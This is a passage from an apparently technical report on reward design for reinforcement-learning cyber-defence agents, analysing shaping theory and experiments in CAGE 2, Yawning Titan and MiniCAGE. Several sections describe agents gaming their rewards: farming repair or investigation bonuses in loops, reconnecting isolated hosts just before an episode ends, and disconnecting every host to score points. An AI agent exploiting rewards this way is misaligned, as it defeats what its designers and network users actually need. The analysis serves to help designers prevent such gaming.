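so the break-even probability falls from 40% to under 7%. An agent could look up each host for 0.1 points, disregard what it found, isolate the host and still come out ahead in many cases. A penalty for acting without evidence avoids this problem, because it makes unchecked containment less attractive without lowering the standard for a target the agent has checked. Paying the bonus only for correct targets, as Cybersec OpenEnv did, would also help.

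The model that Featherless describes hints at how an evidence reward might work in practice. Its reward covered attribution, containment, efficiency, reporting and "gating", which presumably means gathering evidence before acting. Compared with the baseline, the average return rose from 2.720 to 3.238, and the model now contained something in every episode. The ratio of wrong to correct containments fell slightly, from 0.525 to 0.483. But the false-positive rate rose, and the evidence-gated action rate improved by too little to rule out chance. The summary does not give the number of points for gating or specify whether the agent could earn them for a wrong containment, so we can't tell whether the idea is flawed or the number was badly chosen.

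*OpenSec* also suggests explicit verification gates and a supervised warm-up on examples of successful responses, much like the one Lonely Guy used. If a gate blocks containment until the agent has fetched evidence about the target, the designer doesn't need a bonus for fetching it. But the agent can still read the evidence, find nothing suspicious and isolate the host, so doing that would have to reduce the agent's total reward.

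## How do the size of penalties and added bonuses change what is learned?

Some terms in a defence agent's reward represent what the designer wants, such as preventing harm from intruders and not cutting people off from their work. Other terms, such as a few points for examining a suspicious host, only help the agent find a good policy sooner. Researchers call adding these helper terms *reward shaping*.

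A designer can tell whether a reward term states a goal or is only meant to guide learning by asking whether anyone on the network would still care about it once the agent was fully trained. Staff care whether the payroll server is offline, but not how many hosts the agent examined, as long as the defence works. The distinction matters because a term that states a goal has to be able to change which policy is best, while a term that is only meant to guide should leave the best policy unchanged.

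### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that is always safe in this sense. The designer chooses a *potential*, Φ, which gives every state a number, and adds this term to the reward on each turn:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one and γ is the discount factor. The agent gains points when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses them when it moves to one with a lower potential.

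The proof is a matter of adding up. Over three turns, from the starting state s₀ to the final state s₃, the discounted shaping terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential at the end of an episode to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions cannot affect the starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. The same cancellation happens from any later state, so shaping does not change the ranking of actions there either.

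Suppose a network has three hosts, one of them compromised at the start. The potential is the number of clean hosts, and γ is 0.9. One agent restores the compromised host immediately and shuts the attacker out. Another waits a turn, loses a second host, and then restores both hosts one at a time.

| Turn | Clean hosts, early repair | Shaping term | Clean hosts, late repair | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
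| 1 | 3 | +0.7 | 1 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.3 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 3 (end, potential set to 0) | 3 | −3.0 | 3 | −2.0 |
| Discounted total | | −2.0 | | −2.0 |

Both agents end up with −2, the negative of the starting potential. Shaping helps because of when the points arrive. The agent that repairs early gets 0.7 points on the first turn and the one that waits loses 1.1, so training can use the difference immediately. Ng and colleagues report that good potentials, such as those based on distance to a goal or subgoals reached, can shorten learning substantially. For a defence agent, the potential could fall as the attacker gets closer to a critical server.

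Designers can easily forget to set the final potential to zero. If they leave it at its real value, each clean host at the end of this episode is worth an extra 0.73 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would still be worth 0.37 after 100 turns. The agent would then have a reason to clean hosts in the last few turns, like the agent that reconnects its isolated nodes just before the end to collect Yawning Titan's bonus.

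Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant, potential-based shaping is the only change that preserves the best policies in every environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. For instance, a penalty for an action that no good policy uses is harmless, but the designer has to know the task well to be sure of that.

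Bates and colleagues (2026) leave open whether anyone can construct a suitable potential for cyber defence, where the agent sees only part of the network. The sum above does not depend on what the agent sees, so a simulator that tracks the full state can calculate it. Finding a potential that helps may be harder. If an attacker takes over a host undetected, the potential drops and the agent loses points for something it did not observe, which could hinder training more than help it.

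### Why a disruption penalty has to change the best policy

A penalty for each turn a host spends offline is not potential-based. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes direct shaping, which adds the value of the agent's state to the reward on every turn, from potential-based shaping, which adds only the change in that value.

In the ten-host example, keeping one host offline for 60 turns at 0.1 points a turn loses 6 points. A designer who had read the theorem might try to make this penalty safe by defining the potential as −0.1 times the number of hosts offline. Ignoring discounting, the agent would then lose 0.1 points when it isolated the host, lose nothing while the host stayed offline, and get the 0.1 points back at the end of the episode, for a total of zero. The designer would have unintentionally removed the disruption penalty. Isolating all ten hosts on the first turn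 would also total zero, while the careful policy would still lose an average of 8 points from the attacks it misses.

A disruption penalty is meant to make the best policy different from the one that stops the most attacks. The penalty is part of the objective, and the theorem can't be used to choose its size.

### Bonus loops

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to terms that are not potential-based. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe two such bugs in robotics. In the first, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a destination gets extra points for staying balanced. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles. In the second, a robot footballer gets extra points for reaching the ball, and these can add up to more than the points for scoring goals.

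There appears to be no published case of a defence agent caught in such a loop, so this example is invented. It uses the rewards of CAGE 2, where the agent loses 1 point for restoring a computer and 0.1 points for each turn that an attacker has administrator access to an office computer. The designer thinks the agent restores computers too rarely and adds a bonus of 2 points each time it restores a compromised one.

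| Turn | CAGE 2 reward | With repair bonus | With potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gains user access to an office computer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker gains administrator access | −0.1 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Agent restores the computer | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total for the cycle | −1.1 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

With the bonus, the agent gains 0.9 points each time it cleans up after the attacker breaks in. It can complete 33 of these cycles in 99 turns and score 29.7, while an agent that keeps the attacker out for the whole episode scores 0. The risk of disrupting the operational server limits the exploit only a little. Each turn of disruption loses 10 points, so a cycle still gains points on average if it has less than a 9% chance of causing one.

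The last column gives a compromised computer a potential of −2, again ignoring discounting. The agent still receives 2 points for the repair, but it lost 2 points when the attacker took the computer. This encourages the agent to repair the computer without letting it profit from allowing the computer to be taken again.

A bonus for investigating creates an even simpler loop because it needs no attacker. In CAGE 2, analysing a host carries no penalty. If the designer adds 0.2 points for each analysis, an agent can examine the same clean computer for 100 turns and earn 20 points. The bonus also acts as a 0.2-point penalty on every other action, because the agent forgoes the bonus whenever it does something else. Without the bonus, restoring an office computer breaks even after ten turns of prevented access. With the bonus, it takes twelve turns, and with a bonus of 1 point it would take twenty.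 Giving the bonus only once per host limits the total to 2.6 points across CAGE 2's 13 hosts.

Yawning Titan's published rewards contain a term that the agent could exploit in a loop. In the partial list that Bates and colleagues reproduce, the agent earns four times any reduction in a node's vulnerability but loses nothing when vulnerability rises. If a user configures the simulator so that restoring a node also returns its vulnerability to the original level, the agent could repeatedly lower the vulnerability and restore the node. If each reduction is *r*, this cycle earns 4*r* − 1.5 points over two turns, while doing nothing earns 1 point. The cycle is better than idling only if *r* exceeds 0.625, which is a very large reduction because vulnerability has a maximum of 1, where attacks never fail. Subtracting four times any increase in vulnerability would remove this exploit for any *r*.

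Hicks and colleagues recommend using as little shaping as possible and documenting the reason for every reward term. Writing down the reason for the 2-point repair bonus, for example, would give a designer a chance to consider what happens when the agent earns it twice.

### Rescaling everything and rescaling one thing

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy doesn't change. Multiplying only some of the rewards changes how the agent trades one harm against another. The average losses in the ten-host example with a linear penalty are as follows.

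| Policy | Original penalties | All penalties × 6 | Only the isolation penalty × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, then isolate one host | 14 | 84 | 44 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 240 | 40 |
| Isolate everything | 70 | 420 | 420 |

The careful policy is best in the first two columns. In the last one, doing nothing is better.

These rankings describe an ideal learner. A real training algorithm has settings with fixed sizes, so rescaling the rewards changes how large they are relative to those settings. PPO's objective, for example, usually includes a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps the agent exploring. If every reward shrinks to a tenth of its size and the code does not correct for this, this bonus counts for ten times as much relative to the rewards. PPO's value network also has to predict returns of a different size. GRPO avoids most of this because it divides by the standard deviation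 of the rewards, which cancels any uniform rescaling.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Bates and colleagues published an early study of these questions in cyber defence, a 2023 paper on reward shaping. They worked in CAGE 2 and started from the agent that had won the competition, which combined PPO with a fixed rule for choosing the most effective decoy on each host. The organisers had since fixed two bugs in the simulator, and the agent's average score over 100 turns against the B-line attacker fell from −13.76 to −15.99 after it was retrained in the new version. The researchers used the retrained agent as their baseline.

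For each set of rewards, the researchers trained the agent from scratch 15 times, for 75,000 episodes each time, and tested the results over 1,000 episodes. On every turn, the simulator recorded one score under the altered rewards and another under the original ones. The agent learned from the altered rewards, and the researchers used the original ones to compare all the agents on one scale.

One set of experiments changed the size of the penalties. The table gives average scores over 100 turns.

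| Penalties during training | Office computer | Server or restore | Disruption | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All divided by 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| All multiplied by 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | −16.13 | −17.24 |
| Only the larger ones multiplied by 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | −15.68 | −42.21 |

Against B-line, none of the differences was statistically significant. The agents with larger penalties learned faster during the first 10,000 episodes, and the agent with smaller penalties took much longer to reach the same level. The researchers think the small penalties gave that agent too weak a signal.

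Against Meander, two of the agents did far worse than the baseline, and the differences were significant. Dividing every penalty by ten can't change which policy is best, so the score of −43.70 must come from training that went wrong. This is the study's clearest example of a mathematically harmless change having a large effect in practice.

The score of −42.21 is harder to interpret. The relative sizes of the penalties changed, and the list of values implies that the restore penalty grew along with the others. If so, restoring an office computer lost as much as 100 turns of attacker control over it, and in a 100-turn episode the restore would never directly save as much as it lost. Meander takes over each subnet before moving on, while B-line passes through quickly, so a defender that neglects office computers should do worse against Meander, which fits the result. But the agent with uniformly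 smaller penalties failed by almost the same amount with the relative sizes unchanged, so training trouble could account for both failures.

The scores at different episode lengths show that both failing agents lost about half a point a turn between turns 50 and 100, compared with 0.16 for the baseline. An agent would lose that much if it restored a machine every second turn, or if it left five ordinary hosts under the attacker's control. The study doesn't report the counts of actions or compromised hosts that would show which happened.

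### Positive rewards and curiosity

In another set of experiments, the agent earned points on every turn that would normally have scored 0. The researchers tried 0.1 and 1 point. They also tested *curiosity*, a bonus that the agent generates for itself. A small neural network predicts the next state, and the agent earns more when the prediction is wrong, which encourages it to try unfamiliar things. Standard deviations are in brackets.

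| Addition to the original rewards | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −15.99 (5.49) | −17.00 (4.29) |
| 0.1 points for a clean turn | −15.46 (4.96) | −17.01 (5.77) |
| 1 point for a clean turn | −15.85 (5.11) | −17.21 (6.42) |
| Curiosity | −18.13 (9.99) | −18.97 (7.81) |

The small improvements against B-line were not significant. The researchers describe the agent with the 1-point reward as worse than the baseline against Meander, but the gap is only 0.2 points and they give no P-value for it.

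A bonus for clean turns changes the objective because the other turns do not receive it. Suppose the attacker controls one office computer, would not spread from it, and would not return after a restore. Under the original rewards, restoring the computer is worthwhile if more than ten turns remain. With a bonus of 0.1 points per clean turn, six remaining turns are enough, and with a bonus of 1 point, two are enough. The agents therefore had a much stronger incentive to restore office computers, yet their scores barely changed, perhaps because a well-trained agent seldom faces such a close decision.

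Bates and colleagues also conclude that the positive rewards did not lead the agent to avoid scanning hosts that might be compromised. The agent probably could not have gained by not scanning, because CAGE 2 calculates its penalties from the hosts the attacker actually controls. The risk would be greater if the reward were based on *detected* intrusions.

Curiosity lowered the average score against both attackers and made it more variable. Raising the bonus a hundredfold in a single shorter run did not help either. In earlier work, curiosity had improved scores. According to the 2023 paper, it nearly doubled the score of the agent that won the first CAGE challenge, and in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* it improved the best scores in CAGE 2 from about −10 to between −2 and −4. One explanation the researchers offer is that the fixed decoy rule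 left less for the agent to discover. Another is that part of curiosity's earlier success came from unorthodox strategies that exploited bugs in the simulator, which the organisers later fixed.

The study could easily have missed a real difference of 3 points, nearly a fifth of the baseline's score, so "not significant" here does not mean "no effect". The reported P-values are roughly what a test would give if it treated each of the 15 trained agents as one observation. With a standard deviation of about 5.5, the standard error of the difference between two averages would then be about 2 points. By the same measure, curiosity's worse results could also be chance, and only the two collapses against Meander are beyond doubt.

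The 2023 paper concluded that reward shaping can improve both the speed of learning and the final performance, depending on the technique and the size of the rewards. In 2026, Bates and colleagues called their own 2023 results "inconclusive". They pointed out that the earlier study had measured agents only by their total reward, and had not considered other algorithms, larger networks, the order in which attacker and defender move, the worst outcomes or how reliably training succeeded. None of the 2023 experiments varied the restore penalty alone, and CAGE 2 has no isolation action, so the results are at best indirect evidence about disruption penalties.

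### Later evidence on why size matters

An experiment in the 2026 paper explains one way a seemingly harmless change to the rewards can disrupt training. The agents defended a 10-node network in Yawning Titan and earned 1 point more on turns with no compromised nodes than on other turns. The researchers then added or subtracted a constant from both rewards. Because every episode lasted 100 turns, this could not change the best policy, but at first it greatly affected the agents' performance.

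The researchers traced the problem to the PPO software's limit on the size of each update, which the policy and the value network shared. A value network starts out predicting returns near zero, so if a constant added to every reward makes typical returns strongly negative, the network's early predictions are badly wrong. The large corrections it then needs use up most of the limit and leave little room for improving the policy. Without a constant, the value network's corrections were 4.3 times as large as the policy's. Subtracting 1.5 points from every reward raised that ratio to 14.4.

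Most of the differences disappeared after the researchers gave each network its own limit and adjusted some other settings. In the simplest version of the task, with the attacker moving first, all 25 agents found the best policy at every constant the researchers tried. In the hardest version, with decoys available and the order of moves random, the average number of compromised nodes was between 2.0 and 2.7 for most constants but 5.0 for the largest.

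Rescaling rewards for convenience can therefore affect training. Tholl and colleagues used a formula in their version of CAGE 2 that raises the return of a perfect 32-turn episode from 0 to 80. The best policy stays the same, but the value network has much more to learn before its predictions are useful.

There is less direct evidence on relative sizes. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the attacker follows a fixed heuristic, so changing the rewards cannot teach it new tactics. The paper suggests that attaching larger penalties to an aggressive attacker's actions could lead the defending agent to place more decoys, and that attaching smaller penalties to a stealthy attacker's actions may give the defender little reason to respond.

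In tests by Bates and colleagues, agents trained on CAGE 2's standard rewards also behaved as expected from the ratios, restoring enterprise hosts about 57 times in an average 100-turn episode and office computers about 16 times. The researchers argue that the restore penalty pushes agents away from office computers, where it takes ten times as long to offset, even though the attacker has to pass through them to reach anything important. This explanation is plausible, but an experiment that changed only the restore penalty would test it better.

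They also object that administrator access to the operational server carries the same 1-point penalty as access to an enterprise server, although it puts the attacker one step from the 10-point disruption. This is less of a flaw than it seems, because the disruption would lower the return a turn or two later, and an agent that maximises the return already takes that into account. A designer who wants the agent to learn the danger sooner could give that state a lower potential without changing the best policy. Raising the penalty to 5 points a turn might also teach the agent this, but it would then accept up to five restores elsewhere to avoid a single turn of that access.

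## Can an agent learn restraint without being charged for its actions?

A designer who doubts that anyone can set these ratios well could drop the action penalties and reward only the state of the network. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, tried this in the Yawning Titan simulator. Bates and colleagues (2026) extended the work to more rewards, a second simulator and a second learning algorithm. They conclude that the simplest rewards produce better defenders, and that these defenders can use costly actions sparingly without being penalised for them.

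### Five rewards

The 2026 study compares three sparse rewards with two dense ones.

| Reward | Yawning Titan, per turn | MiniCAGE, per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no node | +1 if the attacker holds no host and is still in the office subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds every node | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse combined | Both of the above | Both of the above |
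| Plain dense | −1 for each node the attacker holds | Not used |
| Dense with action penalties | As plain dense, and −0.5 for a restore or −0.25 for a decoy | CAGE 2's default reward |

MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE 2 with the same rules and fewer bugs. The sparse positive reward in MiniCAGE is presumably unaffected by the attacker's first foothold.

A sparse reward can still be frequent. An agent that keeps the network clean earns the sparse positive point on every turn.

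### Compromises that the reward misses

Returns under different rewards are on different scales, so the researchers needed another way to compare the agents. The simulator also calculates the usual rewards at the end of each turn, so they miss any compromise that the agent cleans up within that turn.

The *ground truth score* fills this gap. For each turn, it is the larger of two counts:

Score = max(nodes compromised within the turn, nodes compromised at the end of the turn)

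If the attacker holds three nodes partway through a turn and the agent then cleans one, the score is 3 (lower is better), although only two nodes are still compromised. The score uses information that only the simulator has, so researchers can use it to evaluate an agent but could not calculate it on a real network.

In one Yawning Titan setting, agents trained on the sparse positive reward earned the maximum 100 points in every 100-turn episode. Their average ground truth score was 0.9, meaning that the attacker held a node, even if only briefly, in nine turns out of ten.

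The 2025 paper describes an earlier form of the score as a 1-point penalty for any turn with a compromise. But its average scores go as low as −26.48 per turn, so the score must already have counted compromised nodes. The 2026 paper reports the same numbers with the sign reversed, so it builds on the earlier runs and is not an independent replication.

The score gives an office computer and a critical server the same weight. It also doesn't measure how the defender's actions affect legitimate users, so an agent could restore a machine on every turn and still get the best possible score.

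### The design

The Yawning Titan networks had 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes arranged in a line, and the attacker always entered through the same node. It attacked on 90% of turns and did nothing on the rest, and its attacks always succeeded. The agent could scan the network or restore a node. In a second version, it could also place decoys.

The researchers trained 25 agents from scratch for each combination of reward, network size and turn order, and tested each agent over 1,000 episodes. They used PPO for the main results and DQN as a check, with mostly default settings.

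They also varied who moved first. In most simulators, the attacker does. In the random order, attacker-first and defender-first turns alternate, starting with either at random, so the attacker sometimes moves twice before the agent can respond. Real attackers and defenders don't take turns, and Hicks and colleagues recommend that designers who keep turns for convenience at least check how much their agents depend on the order.

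### Results in Yawning Titan

The table gives the average ground truth score across all network sizes and turn orders.

| Reward | PPO with decoys | PPO without decoys | DQN with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse combined | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.12 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 4.58 | 1.48 |
| Dense with action penalties | 6.21 | 6.03 | 5.44 |
| Plain dense | 6.29 | 5.84 | 3.80 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 9.92 | 5.98 |

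With PPO and decoys, the attacker held about three times as many nodes under the dense rewards as under the sparse combined reward. The worst 5% of results showed the same pattern, averaging 2.16 under the sparse combined reward, 2.87 under the sparse positive reward and 6.52 under the dense reward with action penalties.

The paper's breakdown by network size reports an average of 8.73 compromised nodes in a network of five, which is impossible. The overall average of 6.21 implies about 1.65 for that network, so the error does not seem to have inflated the main comparison.

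The two dense rewards differ only in their action penalties, so comparing them is the closest thing here to a direct test of whether penalising actions produces restraint. The penalties barely affected the number of compromised nodes, but agents trained with them restored less often. With decoys available, they restored 81 times per episode, compared with 88 without penalties, when the attacker moved first, 41 compared with 60 when the defender moved first, and 81 compared with 89 when the order was random.

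The sparse positive agents showed no such restraint when the attacker moved first. They restored a node on all 100 turns, including about ten that followed a turn when the attacker did nothing. When the defender moved first, they placed decoys on more than 99% of turns. The agents repeated whichever action kept the network clean and had no incentive to skip a turn.

### Why the sparse rewards did better

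In at least one setting, the dense rewards do not favour a worse policy, which rules out the simplest explanation there. When the attacker moves first and there are no decoys, the agent can do no better than restore the entry node every turn, which leaves the network clean at the end of each turn. This policy earns the maximum score under both the sparse positive reward (100) and the plain dense reward (0).

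Restoring every turn is also the best policy with action penalties. It loses 50 points per episode, but skipping a single restore saves 0.5 points and loses 0.9 on average, even before the attacker spreads.

All three rewards have the same best policy, but they differ in how easily agents learn it. In the 50-node network, all 25 agents trained on the sparse positive reward found that policy, compared with 2 of 25 under the plain dense reward and 4 of 25 with action penalties.

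One possible reason is the size of the rewards. On a 50-node network, an agent can lose 50 points a turn under a dense reward, while the sparse positive reward is always 0 or 1. Large negative returns can make the training of PPO's value network crowd out improvements to the policy, as in the experiment that subtracted a constant from every reward. To test whether the minus sign was the cause, the researchers instead gave agents 1 point for each clean node. These agents did about as badly. The researchers did not try dividing the dense reward by the number of nodes, which would separate the effect of density from that of size.

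The DQN results complicate this explanation. Sparse rewards also did better on average with DQN, which has no separate value network competing with the policy.

The paper also reports much steadier training under sparse rewards. Its measure of steadiness uses the return without adjusting for scale, so larger rewards could account for part of the gap. On a scale-adjusted measure of consistency between runs, the plain dense reward and the sparse positive reward tied at 0.12.

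### The effect of turn order

These are the average ground truth scores for PPO agents in the 50-node network with decoys.

| Reward | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse combined | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |
| Sparse positive | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 |
| Dense with action penalties | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |
| Plain dense | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 |
| Sparse negative | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 |

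When the attacker moves first, no agent can average below 0.9, because the attacker takes the entry node on 90% of turns before the agent can respond. A score of 0 is possible when the defender moves first, because a decoy can stop the attack in advance. Under the sparse combined reward, 24 of 25 agents scored 0, so the average of 0.81 comes from the one agent that failed, which must have let the attacker hold about 20 nodes.

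Without decoys, the agent is at a disadvantage when it moves first. It cleans the network, but the attacker retakes the entry node before the simulator calculates the reward. Bates and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that the agent can then earn its point only on the 10% of turns when the attacker does nothing. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward still found the best policy in a two-node network, but their average score, where lower is better, rose to 3.91 with 10 nodes and 12.68 with 50. Agents trained with the plain dense reward did better at both sizes, scoring 1.76 and 8.30.

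When Bates and colleagues adjusted the PPO settings for their experiment on reward constants, all 25 agents trained with sparse positive rewards found the best policy in the 10-node network, up from 10 of 25. The earlier shortfall was therefore a failure of training, although the sparse rewards probably made it more likely.

In the random order, the attacker can attack twice before the agent responds. Without decoys, a perfect agent would face an average of 1.8 compromised nodes after each double attack and 0.9 on the turn in between, which averages 1.35. The sparse positive agents matched this overall average in the 10-node network, while the plain dense agents averaged 6.85.

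In the 50-node network, most PPO agents failed regardless of their reward. The best sparse positive agent scored 0.94, but the average was 26.98. This setting accounts for about two-thirds of the sparse positive reward's overall average of 2.69. DQN did much better. Its sparse positive agents averaged 1.42 across all network sizes in the random order, compared with 6.91 for PPO, so the algorithm mattered as well as the reward.

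### Why penalising only total failure did badly

Under the sparse negative reward, the agent loses nothing as long as one node stays clean. In a 50-node network, it can let the attacker take 49 nodes and still get a perfect return. With decoys and the attacker moving first, these agents averaged a return of 0.0, the best possible, while the attacker held 9.3 nodes.

The penalty also becomes less useful for training as the agent's defence improves. Once the attacker rarely takes the whole network, nearly every episode returns 0, and the agent gets almost no information about which of its actions helped.

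In MiniCAGE, the sparse negative reward penalises disruption of the operational server, the outcome CAGE 2's designers care about most. Agents trained with it allowed 4.93 disruptions per episode, the most of any group.

### The need for a clean start

The sparse positive reward works because each episode begins with a clean network. An untrained agent can earn a point within a turn or two, even by luck, and then learn to keep the network clean for longer.

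Suppose instead that the attacker already holds ten nodes in the Yawning Titan set-up. If every attack reaches a clean node, the attacker takes an average of 0.9 nodes a turn. The agent can restore one, so even with perfect play it gains only a tenth of a node per turn. It would need around 100 turns, the whole episode, to earn its first point, and an untrained agent would almost certainly never earn one. Under the plain dense reward, every successful restore would improve the return immediately.

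The sparse positive reward is also the same whether one node is compromised or fifty, so an agent that cannot clean the whole network has no reason to limit the damage. The sparse combined reward does penalise losing the last node, which may be why it did better in the large networks with random turns.

Hicks and colleagues, whose two lead authors also worked on both reward studies, recommend sparse rewards for tasks that begin in a clean state, but real defenders often don't start in one. They note that some attackers enter a network months or years before they act. They also suggest training on small networks before larger ones, which may make rewards easier to find but does not help an agent that inherits an infected network.

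### Behaviour in MiniCAGE

The advantage of sparse rewards was much smaller in MiniCAGE. The sparse positive agents had an average ground truth score of 1.29, compared with 1.35 for sparse combined, 1.41 for the default reward and 2.77 for sparse negative. The gap between 1.29 and 1.41 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the gap between 1.35 and 1.41 could easily be due to chance. In a summary for non-specialists, Bates and colleagues write that the advantage grows with the size and realism of the environment. The Yawning Titan results support this for size, but the advantage was under 10% in MiniCAGE, which is the more realistic simulator.

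The agents' behaviour differed far more than their scores. The table gives averages per 100-turn episode against the B-line attacker.

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse combined | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Administrator access, operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Administrator access, enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
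| Administrator access, office computers | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Restores of office computers | 62.93 | 62.86 | 16.31 |
| Restores of enterprise hosts | 3.01 | 5.18 | 57.36 |
| All restores | 66.33 | 75.18 | 85.58 |

The sparse positive agents restored about a fifth less often than agents trained on the default reward, even though restoring carried no penalty. They also kept the attacker out of the more sensitive subnets. About 93% of the attacker's administrator access was on office computers, compared with 12% under the default reward.

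This is the study's main evidence that an agent can learn restraint without action penalties, but the restraint was limited. The sparse positive agents still restored a machine on two turns out of three. They restored office computers, where most of the staff presumably work, almost four times as often as the default agents. If those restores were spread evenly over the four office computers an agent can restore, each computer would be interrupted about once every six turns.

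They also allowed about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server. Disruptions were rare in both groups, but stopping the factory is the worst outcome in CAGE 2. The worst 5% of results were worse too, averaging a ground truth score of 3.11 compared with 2.02 for the default reward. Sparse rewards therefore lowered the risk of very bad outcomes in Yawning Titan and raised it in MiniCAGE.

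Bates and colleagues suggest that further tuning might solve this, or that the best way to protect the operational server might be to sacrifice the enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck near its target. They consider that strategy untenable on a real network, though a factory owner might accept it if it kept the factory running.

The behaviour counts do not match the paper's other results. Applying CAGE 2's default penalties to the counts gives a loss of about 73 points per episode for the sparse positive agents and 116 for the default agents. When the researchers scored the agents directly with the default reward, the order reversed, with the sparse positive agents losing 137 points and the default agents 99. Perhaps the counts come from selected agents and the scores from all of them. Until this is resolved, the counts are weak evidence of how a typical agent behaves.

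### What free isolation would reward

None of these agents could isolate a host. The 2025 paper states that it did not use isolation, the 2026 paper left it out of the Yawning Titan experiments, and CAGE 2 has no such action.

The omission matters because isolation lacks a limit that restoring has. An agent can restore only one host a turn, and doing so uses up a turn it could have spent on something else, so it has some reason not to waste restores even without a penalty. An isolated host stays offline until the agent reconnects it. In 13 turns, an agent could disconnect all 13 hosts in CAGE 2 and keep them offline for the rest of the episode.

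Neither study tested an agent that could isolate nodes without a penalty, but we can infer what the sparse positive reward would favour from the rules of their Yawning Titan set-up. Suppose there are no decoys, and isolating the entry node keeps the attacker out altogether.

| Turn order | Points per episode, restoring as well as possible | Points per episode, isolating the entry node at the start |
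|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | 100 | About 99 |
| Defender first | 10 | 100 |
| Random | 14.5 | 99 to 100 |

When the attacker moves first, the agent gains nothing from isolating the node. In the other two turn orders, isolation multiplies the return by seven to ten, and the agent has no reason to reconnect the node. Isolating the other nodes as well would not change the score, so training could settle on a policy that disconnects one node or all of them.

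The table assumes that isolation blocks access from outside. Dstl's *yawning_titan.envs.generic.core.blue_interface.BlueInterface* describes it only as disabling a node's connections to other nodes. If the attacker could still retake the isolated entry node, an agent that also restored the node every turn would earn about 55 points when the order of moves is random, and isolation would add nothing when the defender moves first.

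If the attacker can enter anywhere, isolating every host becomes the best policy. Suppose the agent in the ten-host example earns 1 point for every turn on which the attacker holds no host, and can clean each host as it isolates it. Isolating all ten hosts before the attacker's first move earns 70 points. The careful agent, which watches first, earns nothing for the first 10 turns and then succeeds in 80% of episodes, for an average of 48 points. Even if it always succeeded, it would earn only 60, so isolating everything would still be better.

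| Policy | No isolation penalty | 0.1 per host per turn | The same, capped at 0.15 per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate all ten hosts | 70 | 0 | 59.5 |
| Watch, then isolate one | 48 | 42 | 42 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An uncapped disruption penalty of more than about 0.034 points per host per turn makes the careful policy rank first. A designer can therefore keep the simple reward for a clean network and add only this penalty, but capping it would bring the exploit back.

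Testing whether an agent can learn restraint without action penalties would require an attacker that has to travel through the network. The 1,000-turn environment in Yawning Titan lets agents isolate nodes without penalty by default. But in Dstl's code, each turn the attacker has a 50% chance of trying to infect every clean node directly, and each attempt has a 15% chance of success. Isolation does not appear to block these attempts, so disconnecting the network would do little to protect it.

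Hicks and colleagues describe the general goal of network defence as keeping hosts uncompromised while the system continues to meet its users' demands. The studies' sparse positive reward depends only on the hosts being uncompromised. A designer could include both conditions by giving the point only if the attacker holds no host and every host is online. An agent that isolated every host for the whole episode would then earn nothing, and isolating an infected host would benefit it only if it cleaned and reconnected the host quickly.

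Even this reward has a gap, because it works like a penalty capped at one host. Once the agent has taken one host offline, it has lost the point for that turn, and it loses nothing more by disconnecting the other nine until it has to bring them back.

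## Should disruption be priced or limited by rules?

Companies under attack sometimes deliberately shut down their own systems, at great expense, and a useful defence agent needs to be able to make the same decision. An agent that disconnects a whole network is therefore not always exploiting a badly written reward.

### When companies cut themselves off

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office system. The company's chief executive told Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021) that a supervisor then ordered the pipeline shut down to keep the malware out of the separate network that controls it. Staff stopped all 5,500 miles of pipe between about 5:55 and 6:10, before anyone knew how the attackers had got in or how far they had spread. The company began returning all its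 lines to service on the evening of 12 May. Fortune (2021) reported fuel shortages across much of the eastern United States and a ransom of $4.4 million, most of which the Justice Department recovered.

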